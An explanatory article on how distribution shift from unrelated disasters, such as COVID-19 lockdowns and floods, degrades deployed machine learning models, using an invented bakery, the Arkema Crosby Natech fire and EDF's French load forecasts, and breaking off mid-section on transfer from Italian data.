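# How Deployed Machine Learning Systems Behave When an Unrelated Disaster Shifts Their Inputs

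## How a disaster reaches a model that has nothing to do with it

A machine learning model is a program that extracts patterns from past examples and applies them to new cases. Organisations use such models to forecast electricity demand, order groceries, score borrowers, warn hospital staff about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and drive taxis. All these systems depend on people, markets and infrastructure continuing to produce roughly the same kind of data that the developers used to build them. An unrelated disaster is one that starts outside the model and that the model was not built to predict or manage. For example, a pandemic can disrupt a program that forecasts bread sales, and a power cut can disrupt a car's software. Most of the documented cases come from the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, with a later one from the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Safety engineers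 use the term Natech accident for a physical version of the problem, in which a natural hazard triggers a technological accident, such as a flood causing a chemical release.

### The chain around a deployed model

A deployed model is one step in a chain. Sources such as tills, meters and medical records supply raw data, and other software turns this into inputs, the row of values that the model takes in. The model returns a prediction, which a person or another program uses to make a decision, such as how many loaves to bake or whether to refuse a loan. Once someone records the outcome, developers use it as the label, the true answer against which they check the prediction, and later to retrain the model. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes production systems that predict continuously and retrain periodically on the latest batch of data, so training and use are not clearly separate.

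A disaster can affect any link in the chain from data source to recorded outcome. At the source, a sensor may lose power, or it may keep working while the people it measures stay at home. The software that prepares the inputs may keep using yesterday's records because today's never arrived. The model itself usually does not change, which is a problem because it keeps applying the old pattern to a new situation. At the decision stage, the person who would normally question an odd forecast may be ill or busy with the emergency. Emergency measures can then change both the outcome and the record of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that during COVID-19, policy kept changing how many people fell ill, which epidemic models were trying to predict, while the supply of tests kept changing the models' input data.

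Retraining can make a disaster affect a model even after the disaster ends. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* reports that in many organisations like Meta, engineers often need longer to find and fix a data bug than the system takes to retrain, so a model may learn from corrupt or abnormal data before anyone repairs them. In the same way, a model may be retrained on data from a lockdown or a flood before engineers find and address the problem.

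### Distribution shift and its forms

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In symbols, P₀(x,y) ≠ P₁(x,y), where x is the inputs, y is the outcome, P₀ is the distribution in training and P₁ is the distribution in use. Each joint distribution can be written as P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x), where P(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs and P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome given those inputs.

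The vocabulary is a mess, and many authors write "drift" for the same thing. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected half a dozen rival names for it and published definitions of covariate shift that contradicted one another. They proposed definitions that are now convenient to keep:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. P₀(x) ≠ P₁(x), while P₀(y|x) = P₁(y|x).
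- Concept shift: the relation itself changes. P₀(y|x) ≠ P₁(y|x), and in the pure case P(x) stays put.

These versions suit problems where the inputs cause the outcome. Where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, Moreno-Torres and colleagues instead split the joint distribution into P(x|y)P(y), and call a change in P(y) alone (more people are sick, but with the same symptoms) prior probability shift. They set aside cases where P(x) and P(y|x) change together, which they considered rarer than the others and so hard as to be impossible to solve. Disasters readily change both. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) reported in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* that the pandemic had brought both changes at once to UK banks' models.

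So far x and y have meant the true values, but a model receives only recorded ones. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write the recorded values as x* and y*. This adds two places where things can go wrong: the recording of inputs, P(x*|x), and the recording of outcomes, P(y*|y).

A fault in P(x*|x) produces a missing or stale data feed, which rarely causes a crash. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a mobile app whose prediction systems read old user data and kept running but made poor predictions for people who had just signed up. Six of the engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) had seen missing, incomplete or corrupted data sharply degrade their models.

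A fault in P(y*|y) produces a masked label, an outcome that the disaster or the response to it has hidden, delayed or caused to be recorded as something else. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the outcome, the measured accuracy is only out of date. If labels are missing because of what they would have shown or what the model decided, the measurement is biased, and waiting does not correct it. Leest and colleagues leave label recording out of their study on the ground that it affects only the measurement of performance, which is true only until someone retrains the model on the records.

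### One flood, four routes

An invented bakery forecasts tomorrow's demand for loaves from whether it will be a weekday or a weekend day and whether it will be dry or wet. The model forecasts 100 loaves for a dry weekday and 150 for a dry weekend day, and subtracts 20 for rain. These forecasts match demand exactly except on wet weekend days, when the model forecasts 130 loaves and customers want 90. The model still has this error when a river floods upstream, because the bakery's records contained too few wet weekend days for the model to learn the difference.

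The storm that caused the flood lasts a month, and every weekend is wet. Customers behave on a wet Saturday as they always did, so this is covariate shift. An error that used to occur once a month now occurs on all eight weekend days, and 40 loaves go stale each time.

Meanwhile, the flood closes the nearby offices. On a dry weekday, the model forecasts 100 bread customers, but only 40 come. The inputs look normal because "weekday, dry" is the most common row in the records. This is concept shift, and the bakery discovers it only when it checks the till in the evening.

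Suppose instead that the offices stay open but the flour delivery fails, and the bakery can make only 60 loaves. A hundred people want one, as the model forecast, but the till records 60 sales, so the forecast appears to be wrong by 40 loaves. If the bakery retrains the model on those days alone, it will forecast 60. The bakery will then bake 60 loaves a day even after the flour returns, and 40 customers a day will go home without bread. The forecast will still look perfect because the till records only sales.

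Finally, the water knocks out the weather station, and the feed keeps repeating its last reading, "dry". On a wet weekday, the model forecasts 100 loaves, but customers want 80. The model would have forecast 80 if it had received the correct reading.

| Route | Forecast | True demand | Till record | Visible in the inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (wet weekend day) | 130 | 90 | 90 | Yes: far more wet weekends than usual |
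| Concept shift (offices closed) | 100 | 40 | 40 | No |
| Masked label (no flour) | 100 | 100 | 60 | No |
| Stale feed (weather stuck on "dry") | 100 | 80 | 80 | Partly: it looks like a dry spell |

The last column matters because inputs are available immediately, while labels may take months. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that changes in P(x) can be detected without labels. The bakery could catch the wet weekends that way, but not the empty offices or the missing flour. It could also catch the dead weather station if someone checked the time of the last reading or noticed that the station had reported no rain for a month during a flood.

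Even when a change in the inputs is visible, its cause may not be. Leest and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will leave. They estimated its current performance without new labels by reweighting old labelled records until their mix of inputs matched the new one. When customers had really become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a failed join between two tables had filled in zero activity for half the rows, the data showed a similar decline, but the estimate was off by 0.16. Assuming that nothing had changed would have given a smaller error of 0.09.

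### Why a disaster is unlike slow drift

All four routes exist in ordinary times, and firms cope with them. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) sorts shifts by pace into sudden, gradual, incremental and recurrent, and gives the pandemic as one example of a sudden shift. According to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week at the end of February 2020 to fill the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries. A shop that retrained its models monthly could not have kept up with that change.

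A disaster also shifts many inputs at once. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to score more than five million veterans for their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) found no notable shift in the model's inputs between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, 19 of them had shifted markedly, mostly in the final year, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital admissions and several laboratory values. When the researchers rebuilt the model without the shifted inputs, its performance deteriorated just as much.

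A disaster also affects many users' models at once. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) drew on a survey of 26 banks holding about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them reported that the pandemic had harmed their models' performance, though the survey did not establish how badly. Bholat and colleagues add that banks that buy the same model from the same supplier may all err in the same direction at the same time.

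A disaster also gives a model few precedents to learn from. Some models update themselves as new data come in, but Hollister, in *Here's how to check in on your AI system*, argues that this gradual updating cannot handle a large change, because learning new rules takes a large amount of new data. Factors that nobody thought to include may also suddenly matter; the bakery's model has no input for "offices open". By the time enough data exist, the situation may have changed again. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes one hospital's surgical patients, who in the first wave included fewer planned cases and were sicker on arrival. After the second wave the figures were almost back to where they had been. A model retrained on the first wave would have been wrong when that wave began and wrong again once the figures recovered. One change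 in record-keeping did last, as anaesthetists had begun to note a standard score of patients' fitness more often and kept doing so.

### What a good test score leaves out

Before releasing a model, developers usually measure its error on data they kept out of training. This held-out test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but it can't guard against a disaster because it weights every error by how common the inputs used to be. If e(x) is the average error for inputs x and P₀(x) is their old frequency, the test measures the sum of P₀(x)·e(x) over all inputs. The bakery's model is off by 40 loaves on a wet weekend day. With one such day in 28, the error averages an acceptable 1.4 loaves a day, but if all eight weekend days are wet, it averages 11.4. This is covariate shift alone, where e(x) stays fixed. Under concept shift, e(x) changes as well, and the old data contain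 no information about its new value.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020. Each model returned a set of candidate answers, calibrated to contain the right one 90% of the time. On held-out data from February to July 2020, all eight came near that target, with coverage between 83.6% and 99.9%. After July, coverage ranged from 12% to 100%. It fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Although the held-out data included the first months of the pandemic, the results on them did not show which models would later fail. Standard tests for a shift in the data didn't either, because they flagged all eight tasks. In this one family of models, those that relied more heavily on a single input tended to lose more coverage.

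The choice of measure can hide a decline too. For the veterans' score, Kolla and colleagues saw no notable change in overall accuracy from 2016 to 2020, because most veterans are neither hospitalised nor dead within 90 days and the model correctly left most of them unflagged. Among those it flagged as high-risk, the share who were then hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The pandemic does not explain all of this fall. The largest yearly drop came with the scores of December 2019, whose 90-day window closed in March 2020, when COVID-19 had barely begun to fill American hospitals.

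*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly states that testing before release mostly takes place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. It lists detecting drift among the monitoring problems that are still unsolved.

### When a model is a failure multiplier

A model can get worse during a disaster without making the disaster worse. Two researchers at one hospital reported, in New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives*, that a program for identifying the sickest cancer patients became 30% less likely to identify them correctly during the pandemic. Patients it missed risked not having a timely conversation about end-of-life care. But the figure compares the program with its own earlier performance, so it doesn't show whether clinicians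 working without the program in the same months would have missed more patients or fewer.

A failure multiplier is a system that makes a disaster more harmful than it would have been with the available alternative. Let H(model) be the harm when the organisation relies on the model and H(alternative) the harm when it relies on whatever else it could have used, in the same disaster and over the same period. The model is a failure multiplier if H(model) > H(alternative). *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, raises the question of when AI systems amplify failures and when they dampen them. The answer depends heavily on H(alternative). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about infrastructure failures, whose consequences depend on the available alternatives, the functions affected and the length of the disruption.

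The same flood can make the bakery's model do worse or better than the baker's old rule, which is to make as many loaves as were sold on the previous weekday. Suppose the flood closes the offices for five dry weekdays. The model forecasts 100 loaves every day and wastes 300 in total. The rule wastes 60 on the first day and none after that, so using the model multiplies the waste by five. In the week after the flour shortage, the rule starts from the 60 loaves that the till last recorded. The bakery then bakes and sells 60 each day, and 200 customers go without bread over five days. If nobody has retrained the model, it still forecasts 100, which is enough to serve them all.

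The number of errors also doesn't measure the harm they do. A stale loaf wastes some flour, while a missing one may leave somebody without a meal, so equal numbers of each may not do equal harm. The alternative to the model must also still be available after the disaster. The bakery can't go back to its old rule if the only person who knows it lives on the far side of the river.

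## How investigators study industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards

The word "Natech" goes back to the phrase "na-tech events" in *Natural Disasters in the United States as Release Agents of Oil, Chemicals* (Showalter and Myers, 1994). Researchers had generally treated natural and technological disasters as separate subjects, and Showalter and Myers wanted to know how often the two had combined in the United States between 1980 and 1989. They reviewed the literature, contacted people working on hazards and sent a questionnaire to the emergency management agencies of all 50 states. They concluded that combined events were becoming more common while preparations for them remained cursory, and they urged the states to keep records.

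PreventionWeb's *Natech*, a United Nations reference page, lists fires, explosions and toxic or radioactive releases at sites that process, store or transport dangerous substances as examples of Natech accidents. Krausmann and Necci (2021), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, point out that minor natural hazards cause such accidents too. An earlier review of practice in the European Union found that people badly underestimated lightning and low temperatures as triggers and overestimated earthquakes and high winds.

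### The fire at Arkema Crosby

One of the best-documented Natech accidents happened in 2017 at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The fullest account is *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not enforce regulations.

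The plant made organic peroxides, which other factories use to make plastics. Peroxides slowly decompose, and they decompose faster as they get warmer. Above a certain temperature, the reaction speeds itself up until the peroxides catch fire. Arkema kept the most sensitive ones in seven refrigerated warehouses. If the mains power failed, emergency generators would start. If the cooling still failed, staff could use liquid nitrogen or move the peroxides into refrigerated trailers.

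On Friday 25 August, with Hurricane Harvey approaching, Arkema stopped production and left a "ride-out crew" on site. Employees with decades of experience there expected light flooding. By Sunday afternoon, parts of the site were under 1.2 metres of water. The crew moved peroxides into trailers and by that night had cut power to six of the seven warehouses to prevent short circuits. At about 2 a.m. on Monday, the water reached the main transformers. The generators started automatically, but the rising water forced the crew to turn them off, and the last warehouse lost its cooling.

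The liquid nitrogen didn't help, because its connections were close to the ground. Misuri (2022), in *Development of a Comprehensive Framework for the Assessment of Technological Scenarios*, recounts that a manager added a 30-centimetre pipe extension, but the water soon covered that too. Then the forklifts and trucks failed, and the crew moved the last 2,160 or so containers by hand in chest-high water. By the end of Monday, nine trailers held about 160 tonnes of peroxides, but three were stuck on low ground with water getting into their fuel tanks.

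On Tuesday, emergency services took the crew out and cleared the area within 2.4 kilometres. They left one highway there open because the hurricane relief effort needed it. Just before midnight on Wednesday, two police officers on that road drove through a cloud of white smoke. Officials closed the road and sent two firefighters to the plant, but they saw no sign of a release. Three of the nine trailers sent no temperature readings, and the others sent only the air temperature inside, which could differ from the temperature of the peroxides. Officials reopened the road. During the night a trailer caught fire, and 21 people sought medical attention after breathing the fumes. Two more trailers burned on Friday. On Sunday, officials set fire to the other six because nobody could safely check what was happening inside them. More than 200 residents could not go home for a week.

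### From an accident to a case record

To compare Arkema with other accidents, investigators have to record the same information about each one. They start by searching accident databases. In the United States, for example, companies must report chemical releases to the Coast Guard's National Response Center.

The investigator then decides which records count, which can change the total a great deal. For Hurricane Harvey, CSB counted 102 releases from industrial sites in the National Response Center's data, including 44 controlled releases, in which plants burned off gas as they shut down before the storm or restarted after it. Misuri reports that one study found 81 releases in the same database and 115 in a Texas state database. Another study, which searched both databases but counted only releases from damaged equipment, found 43. Arkema would be a borderline case under that rule, because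 the flood did not break open a tank or pipe there.

Investigators next consider the hazard and its strength. In *Industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards*, Krausmann, Cozzani and colleagues (2011) describe an earthquake by peak ground acceleration, a flood by the water's maximum height or speed, and lightning by the number of strikes per square kilometre per year. These measures are crude but available for most of the world.

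The record then lists the equipment and how it failed. In *Awareness and mitigation of NaTech accidents*, Renni, Basco and colleagues match types of damage to types of flood. Slowly rising water can make a storage tank collapse or break the pipes connected to it. Water moving faster than one metre per second can also push neighbouring vessels into the tank. Investigators sort the resulting release by size and speed. Krausmann and colleagues use three categories: a leak through a 10-millimetre hole, loss of the whole contents over more than ten minutes, and their loss in under two minutes.

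The last two entries record which safety barriers worked and what people learned. A safety barrier is anything meant to stop an error from causing harm. At Arkema, the generators, the nitrogen and three of the trailers failed. The six trailers on higher ground stayed above the water and were probably still cooling their contents when officials burned them.

The Arkema case suggests that employees' memories can be an unreliable guide to flood risk. Long-serving employees could not recall more than about 60 centimetres of floodwater on the site and remembered a 2001 storm as the worst, but flood records suggest that storms in 1994 and 2015 flooded it more severely. A 2007 map put the whole site in a floodplain, and the company's insurer repeated this in 2016, but the staff, apart from one former manager, seemed unaware of it. CSB's *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*, a summary of the investigation,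 adds that federal rules require companies to keep data on past incidents for only five years.

### What the databases contain and what they miss

Elisabeth Krausmann of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and several colleagues used this method in a 2011 study of earthquakes, floods and lightning. According to Misuri, they analysed 1,072 Natech accidents using five major industrial accident databases. Lightning had caused more than 67% of these accidents. Natech accidents made up 2 to 5% of all accidents in the databases, and researchers later found a similar share in a much larger collection. They used a machine learning classifier to help screen more than 826,000 reports made to the National Response Center between 1990 and 2017, and classed 3.98% of them as Natech.

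Storage tanks and pipes were damaged most often. Misuri cites a related study of 272 flood accidents in which tanks made up 74% of the damaged equipment. In another study, of nearly 80 earthquake accidents, pipes made up about 65% and tanks most of the rest. Those earthquakes damaged about 750 pieces of equipment, more than nine per accident. Because a single natural event often damages many pieces of equipment at once, Krausmann and colleagues include a step in their risk assessment to identify credible combinations of failures.

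The 2 to 5% range is a share of reported accidents, not the chance that a flood or an earthquake will cause an accident at a particular plant. Small accidents often go unreported, which distorts the data. Researchers first used earthquake records to estimate how often flammable substances ignite after escaping from a storage tank, and got 76%. A larger set of records later gave 5.8% for liquids and 32.1% for gases. Misuri treats the first figure as an upper limit because the early records probably left out many spills that never caught fire.

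Reporting also varies by region. In one collection of more than 9,000 Natech accidents over 70 years, fewer than 70 happened outside North America and Europe. Misuri suggests under-reporting or less industry as possible reasons. Less industry can't explain the whole gap, because the rest of the world includes Japan and China. According to PreventionWeb, companies often treat information about their hazards as confidential unless the law requires disclosure.

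Even when an accident is reported, the report may lack the detail investigators need. Misuri wanted to know how often natural hazards disable safety barriers, but the records contained too little information about barriers to answer this statistically.

### Barriers that fail together

A natural hazard can damage a plant and at the same time disable whatever was meant to contain the damage. In the Czech Republic in 2002, a flood lifted chlorine tanks off their supports and tore the safety valves off a full one, releasing more than 80 tonnes of chlorine. Krausmann and Necci also describe earthquakes that crack the walls built to contain spills, power cuts that disable automatic shut-off valves, and broken water systems that leave plants without cooling or water for fighting fires. Blocked roads keep emergency crews out and residents in. Krausmann and Necci say many operators nevertheless assume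 that barriers designed for ordinary accidents will survive a natural disaster, and that outside power and water will still be available if their own systems fail.

When one event makes several parts or barriers fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Renni and colleagues consider such failures very likely in Natech accidents.

In an invented example, a plant has a backup generator and an outside fire crew, and each fails 10% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A flood then raises each one's chance of failure to 50%. If the failures are still independent, the chance that both fail rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, 25 times as high.

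In a real flood, the two barriers are unlikely to fail independently, because the same flooded road may stop both the generator's fuel delivery and the fire engine. If each barrier fails with probability p and the correlation between the failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.5, that chance is 25% if the failures are uncorrelated, 40% if the correlation is 0.6, and 50% if it is perfect. It falls below 25% only if the correlation is negative, meaning that one barrier is more likely to work when the other fails.

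The problem could easily go unnoticed in the plant's records. Suppose 1% of the occasions when the plant needs its barriers occur during such floods, and the two barriers fail independently of each other on any given occasion. Over all occasions, both barriers fail 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 25% = 1.24% of the time. That is barely more than the 1% expected without floods, yet about a fifth of the double failures happen during floods.

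Arkema made this kind of mistake in 2013, when a company team studied what would happen if the refrigerated warehouses lost power. The team rated the risk without safeguards as intolerable. It then credited the generators with reducing the risk by two levels, and the nitrogen and the option of moving the peroxides with one level each. Together, these four levels made the risk tolerable. The team's report did not mention flooding.

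Under the chemical industry's guidelines, a safeguard receives credit only if it is effective, can be checked, and is independent of both the event that starts the accident and the other safeguards. Arkema's internal guidance also required independence from the starting event. CSB found that none of the safeguards qualified in a flood as deep as Harvey's, so none should have received credit. When CSB reran the assessment with such a flood as the cause, the event was much rarer than an ordinary power cut but had more severe consequences. Without credit for safeguards, the risk fell in a category that required Arkema to consider further protection.

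How far Arkema could have foreseen the accident is disputed. The company called the fire an act of God. Krausmann and Necci reply that it might have been avoidable if Arkema had considered all the available information, including the earlier floods, and say they have never seen a Natech accident that was truly unforeseeable. Harvey's floodwater, however, rose more than 60 centimetres above the level of a 500-year flood, which has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year. CSB concluded that the safeguards would probably have coped with a 100-year flood. The depth of the water was therefore hard to predict, but anyone who asked what a deep flood would do to the generators, the nitrogen connections and the trailers could have seen that they had to stay above the water.

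### Putting impaired barriers into a risk assessment

Misuri offers a way to include impaired barriers in a risk assessment. An active barrier, such as a sprinkler system, has to switch on when needed. If F₀ is its usual probability of failing to do so, its probability of failing during a natural hazard is

F = φ + (1 − φ)F₀

where φ is the chance that the hazard itself disables the barrier. A barrier that usually fails 10% of the time would fail 50% of the time if φ were about 0.44. A passive barrier, such as a wall around a tank, has nothing to switch on, so Misuri lowers its effectiveness instead, from E₀ to (1 − φ)E₀.

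The accident records could not supply φ, so Misuri asked experts to judge how likely floods and earthquakes were to disable 16 types of barrier. The experts answered on a scale from "impossible" to "certain", which Misuri converted into numbers from 0 to 1. Each barrier's φ was the median of 38 experts' answers. More than half of these experts thought a flood would disable five of the nine active barriers, including hydrants and gas detectors. They said the same of only one kind of protection among the seven passive barriers, the walls and basins that hold spilled liquid.

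These values are opinions about barriers in general and can't replace an inspection of a particular site. The formula also adjusts each barrier separately, so an analyst still has to consider whether the same water would reach several of them. Misuri left out emergency teams and procedures, partly because their performance varies widely from site to site. This omission is a significant gap for anyone applying the method to software, where the main barrier is often a person who checks the output.

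### Six questions for a software case

Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) connect Natech accidents with AI in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, which classifies disasters by cause, including combinations of natural, technological and AI causes. In one example, an earthquake damages a power grid and the AI system managing the grid then makes matters worse. Their examples of natural disasters combined with AI failures are hypothetical. They mention Natech only briefly, defining it in a footnote, and do not use the Natech method to investigate an actual failure.

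Misuri's distinction between direct and indirect paths makes the method easier to apply to software. Most Natech risk assessments assume a direct path, in which the hazard breaks a tank or pipe and the contents escape. Misuri adds an indirect path, in which the equipment stays intact but loses something it depends on. At Arkema, the peroxides lost their cooling. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and a tsunami flooded the backup generators, so the reactors could no longer be cooled. A machine learning model usually fails by an indirect path too. The program still runs, but the disaster has changed or cut off the data it depends on.

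An investigator can therefore ask six questions about a software failure. The table applies them to Arkema and to the invented bakery in the weeks when a flood has closed the nearby offices.

| Question | Arkema | Bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what happened, and how severe was it? | A hurricane flood more than 1.5 metres deep in places | A river flood that closes the nearby offices |
| Input route: how did it reach the system? | Water cut off the power for cooling | Office workers stop buying bread, but the inputs still show a dry weekday |
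| Model error: what went wrong, and by how much? | Peroxides became too warm and caught fire | The model forecasts 100 loaves when customers want 40 |
| State of the barriers: which ones worked, and which had the disaster disabled? | Generators, nitrogen and three trailers failed; six trailers probably still worked | The baker who would normally correct the forecast is stuck across the river |
| Consequence: who or what suffered, and how badly? | 21 people sought medical attention and more than 200 left their homes | 60 loaves go stale each weekday |
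| Recovery: how did it end, and what remained different? | Officials burned the last trailers, and Arkema commissioned a flood study | Customers return, but a model retrained during the closure would now forecast too few loaves |

The third question replaces the plant investigator's entries for equipment, failure and release, and its answer should give the size and direction of the model's error. The fourth question separates that error from the failure to catch it. If the baker had been at work to notice the error, the same forecast might have led to no wasted bread after the first day. The same questions apply to an electricity forecast during a lockdown or a robotaxi in a blackout.

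The comparison is weakest on physical damage. Engineers can estimate the chance that water of a given depth will break a particular kind of tank, because they know something about the tank's strength and have records of earlier floods. A model has no such strength to measure, and there is no agreed way to measure a shift in its data as depth measures a flood. In Lee's supply-chain study, standard tests for a shift did not show which models would fail. The severity of a pandemic also doesn't show how badly it affected a given model.

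A model can also fail without anyone noticing, because a wrong forecast looks just like a right one until someone compares it with the outcome. At Arkema, the temperature readings were little help, but smoke eventually made the failure visible. Under-reporting is therefore likely to be worse for software than for chemical plants. American companies must also report chemical releases, while a grocer does not have to report a month of inaccurate forecasts of bread sales. The known software cases are mostly those that someone chose to measure and publish, so they cannot show how common such failures are.

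Software is also much easier to change than a chemical plant. Arkema could not raise its generators in the middle of a flood, whereas a software team can often switch off or replace a model within hours. This can shorten a failure considerably, but a hurried change may introduce a new error or destroy evidence. An investigator can't rerun the old model to find out what went wrong unless the team has kept it and the data it received.

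## Electricity demand forecasts in France during the 2020 lockdown

An electricity grid can store very little of what its customers use, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as people consume at any moment. Producers and grid operators therefore forecast demand, or "load", and schedule power stations to match. They prepare power that nobody needs if the forecast is too high and may run short if it is too low. Wang and Wang (2021) point out in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* that forecast errors also affect the operating reserve, the spare capacity for when a supplier fails, because its size depends partly on peak load.

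In March 2020, demand forecasts at EDF, France's main electricity provider, suddenly became far too high. Meters still worked and data on actual demand still arrived quickly, so EDF researchers could compare a dozen ways of correcting the forecasts on the same days.

### Why the model forecast too much

EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each input its own smooth curve and adds the curves up:

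y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + ε

Here y is the load, β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve fitted to past data, and ε is the remaining error. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe a version with 48 separate models, one for each half-hour of the day. Each one takes in:

- the calendar: the day of the week, the time of year, whether the clocks are on summer time, and a long-term trend
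- the temperature, both current and averaged over the preceding period
- the load at the same time one day earlier and one week earlier.

The model weights the previous day's load differently for each day of the week, which allows it to reproduce the usual rise in load from Sunday to Monday and the usual fall from Friday to Saturday.

During the lockdown, French electricity consumption fell by about 10%, according to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021). Obst and colleagues found that every day's load curve came to resemble a Saturday's. The previous day's load was one of the model's inputs, but that alone could not correct the forecasts. As a simplified example, suppose the noon load is usually 50 gigawatts (GW) on a Sunday and 60 GW on a Monday, so the model has learned to multiply Sunday's load by 1.2. If the load on a lockdown Sunday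 is 48 GW, the model forecasts 57.6 GW for Monday, but the actual load is 50 GW.

The lockdown mainly caused concept shift. Mild Mondays in March were common in the training data, but in 2020 electricity demand on such days was much lower.

### How large the errors were

Obst and colleagues trained the model on French data from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested it on three later periods. The first, from 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020, was before the lockdown. The second, from 16 March to 15 April, covered the month when behaviour changed abruptly. The third ran from 16 April to 7 June. The lockdown officially began at midday on 17 March, but consumption had already changed on 16 March.

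They measured the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the true load:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |y − ŷ| / y

where ŷ is the forecast and n is the number of forecasts. They also used the root mean squared error (RMSE), in megawatts (MW), which squares the errors before averaging them and so gives more weight to large ones.

The standard model's mean absolute percentage error rose from 1.39% before the lockdown to 4.83% in the first month, then fell to 3.12% in the last period. Its root mean square error rose from 1,085 MW before the lockdown to 2,961 MW in the first month. The higher figure is roughly the output of two or three French nuclear reactors.

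Even so, EDF's model remained more accurate than the simplest alternative in the study, an ARIMA model that forecasts load from recent load. The ARIMA model had a MAPE of 5.44% in the first month and 5.59% afterwards. Experts still had to correct the forecasts from EDF's model by hand. Obst and colleagues do not report how accurate the corrected forecasts were or what the errors cost, so the harm is unknown.

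### Correcting the model after each error

A few weeks of lockdown provide too little data to build a model from scratch. One solution, used by Obst and colleagues, is to keep the old curves and give each one a multiplier that sets how much it counts. They revised the multipliers after every observation with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change over time.

If f is the list of the curves' values and θ is the list of multipliers, the forecast is θᵀf, the sum of each value times its multiplier. When the true load y arrives, the filter calculates

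K = Pf / (fᵀPf + σ²)

θ_new = θ + K(y − θᵀf)

P_new = P − KfᵀP + Q

P is the uncertainty about the multipliers, σ² is the random variation in load, and Q is how much the multipliers may change from one day to the next. K determines how strongly the filter reacts to an error. It is larger when the multipliers are uncertain and smaller when the load is noisy.

Suppose the filter has a single multiplier, θ = 1, with P = 0.0001 and σ² = 1, and the old model forecasts f = 50 GW. The true load turns out to be 45 GW, so the error is −5 GW. Then K = (0.0001 × 50) / (0.0001 × 50² + 1) = 0.005 / 1.25 = 0.004, and the new multiplier is 1 − 0.004 × 5 = 0.98. The next time the old model forecasts 50 GW, the filter forecasts 49 GW, which corrects a fifth of the error.

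Now suppose the forecasters know a lockdown is starting and mark it as a break by adding a large Q, which raises P to 0.0036. The first forecast of the lockdown is still 50 GW, because a larger Q does not specify the size or direction of the change. But K becomes 0.18 / 10 = 0.018, so after the first observation the multiplier drops to 0.91. The next forecast is 45.5 GW, which corrects nine-tenths of the error. P then falls to 0.00036 (plus the usual Q), and the filter becomes less sensitive again.

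Marking the break made the filter much more accurate in the French test. With Q set to zero throughout, its MAPE in the first month was 4.81%, hardly better than the standard model's. With Q chosen to suit the years before the lockdown, the MAPE was 3.66%. When the researchers also marked 16 March as a break, it fell to 2.73%.

### Fine-tuning and the lesson from Italy

Multipliers can only stretch or shrink the old curves. Fine-tuning adjusts all the coefficients β that define the model, including the curves' shapes. It starts from the old values and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces L(β), the sum of squared errors on the lockdown days so far:

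β ← β − α∇L(β)

The gradient ∇L(β) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so each step moves β the opposite way, and α sets the size of the step. Obst and colleagues stopped after 50 to 100 steps, which kept the model close to what it had learned from more than seven years of data. Its MAPE in the first month was 2.78%, almost as low as that of the Kalman filter with a marked break. Fine-tuning mainly changed the weights on earlier load. Monday's weight fell sharply and Saturday's rose, because the usual changes in load from one day to the next had disappeared.

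Neither method can help until some lockdown data exist. Italy, however, had gone into national lockdown on 9 March, a week before French consumption changed. The researchers built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards, and applied the changes to the French model:

β_France,new = β_France,old + ρ(β_Italy,new − β_Italy,old)

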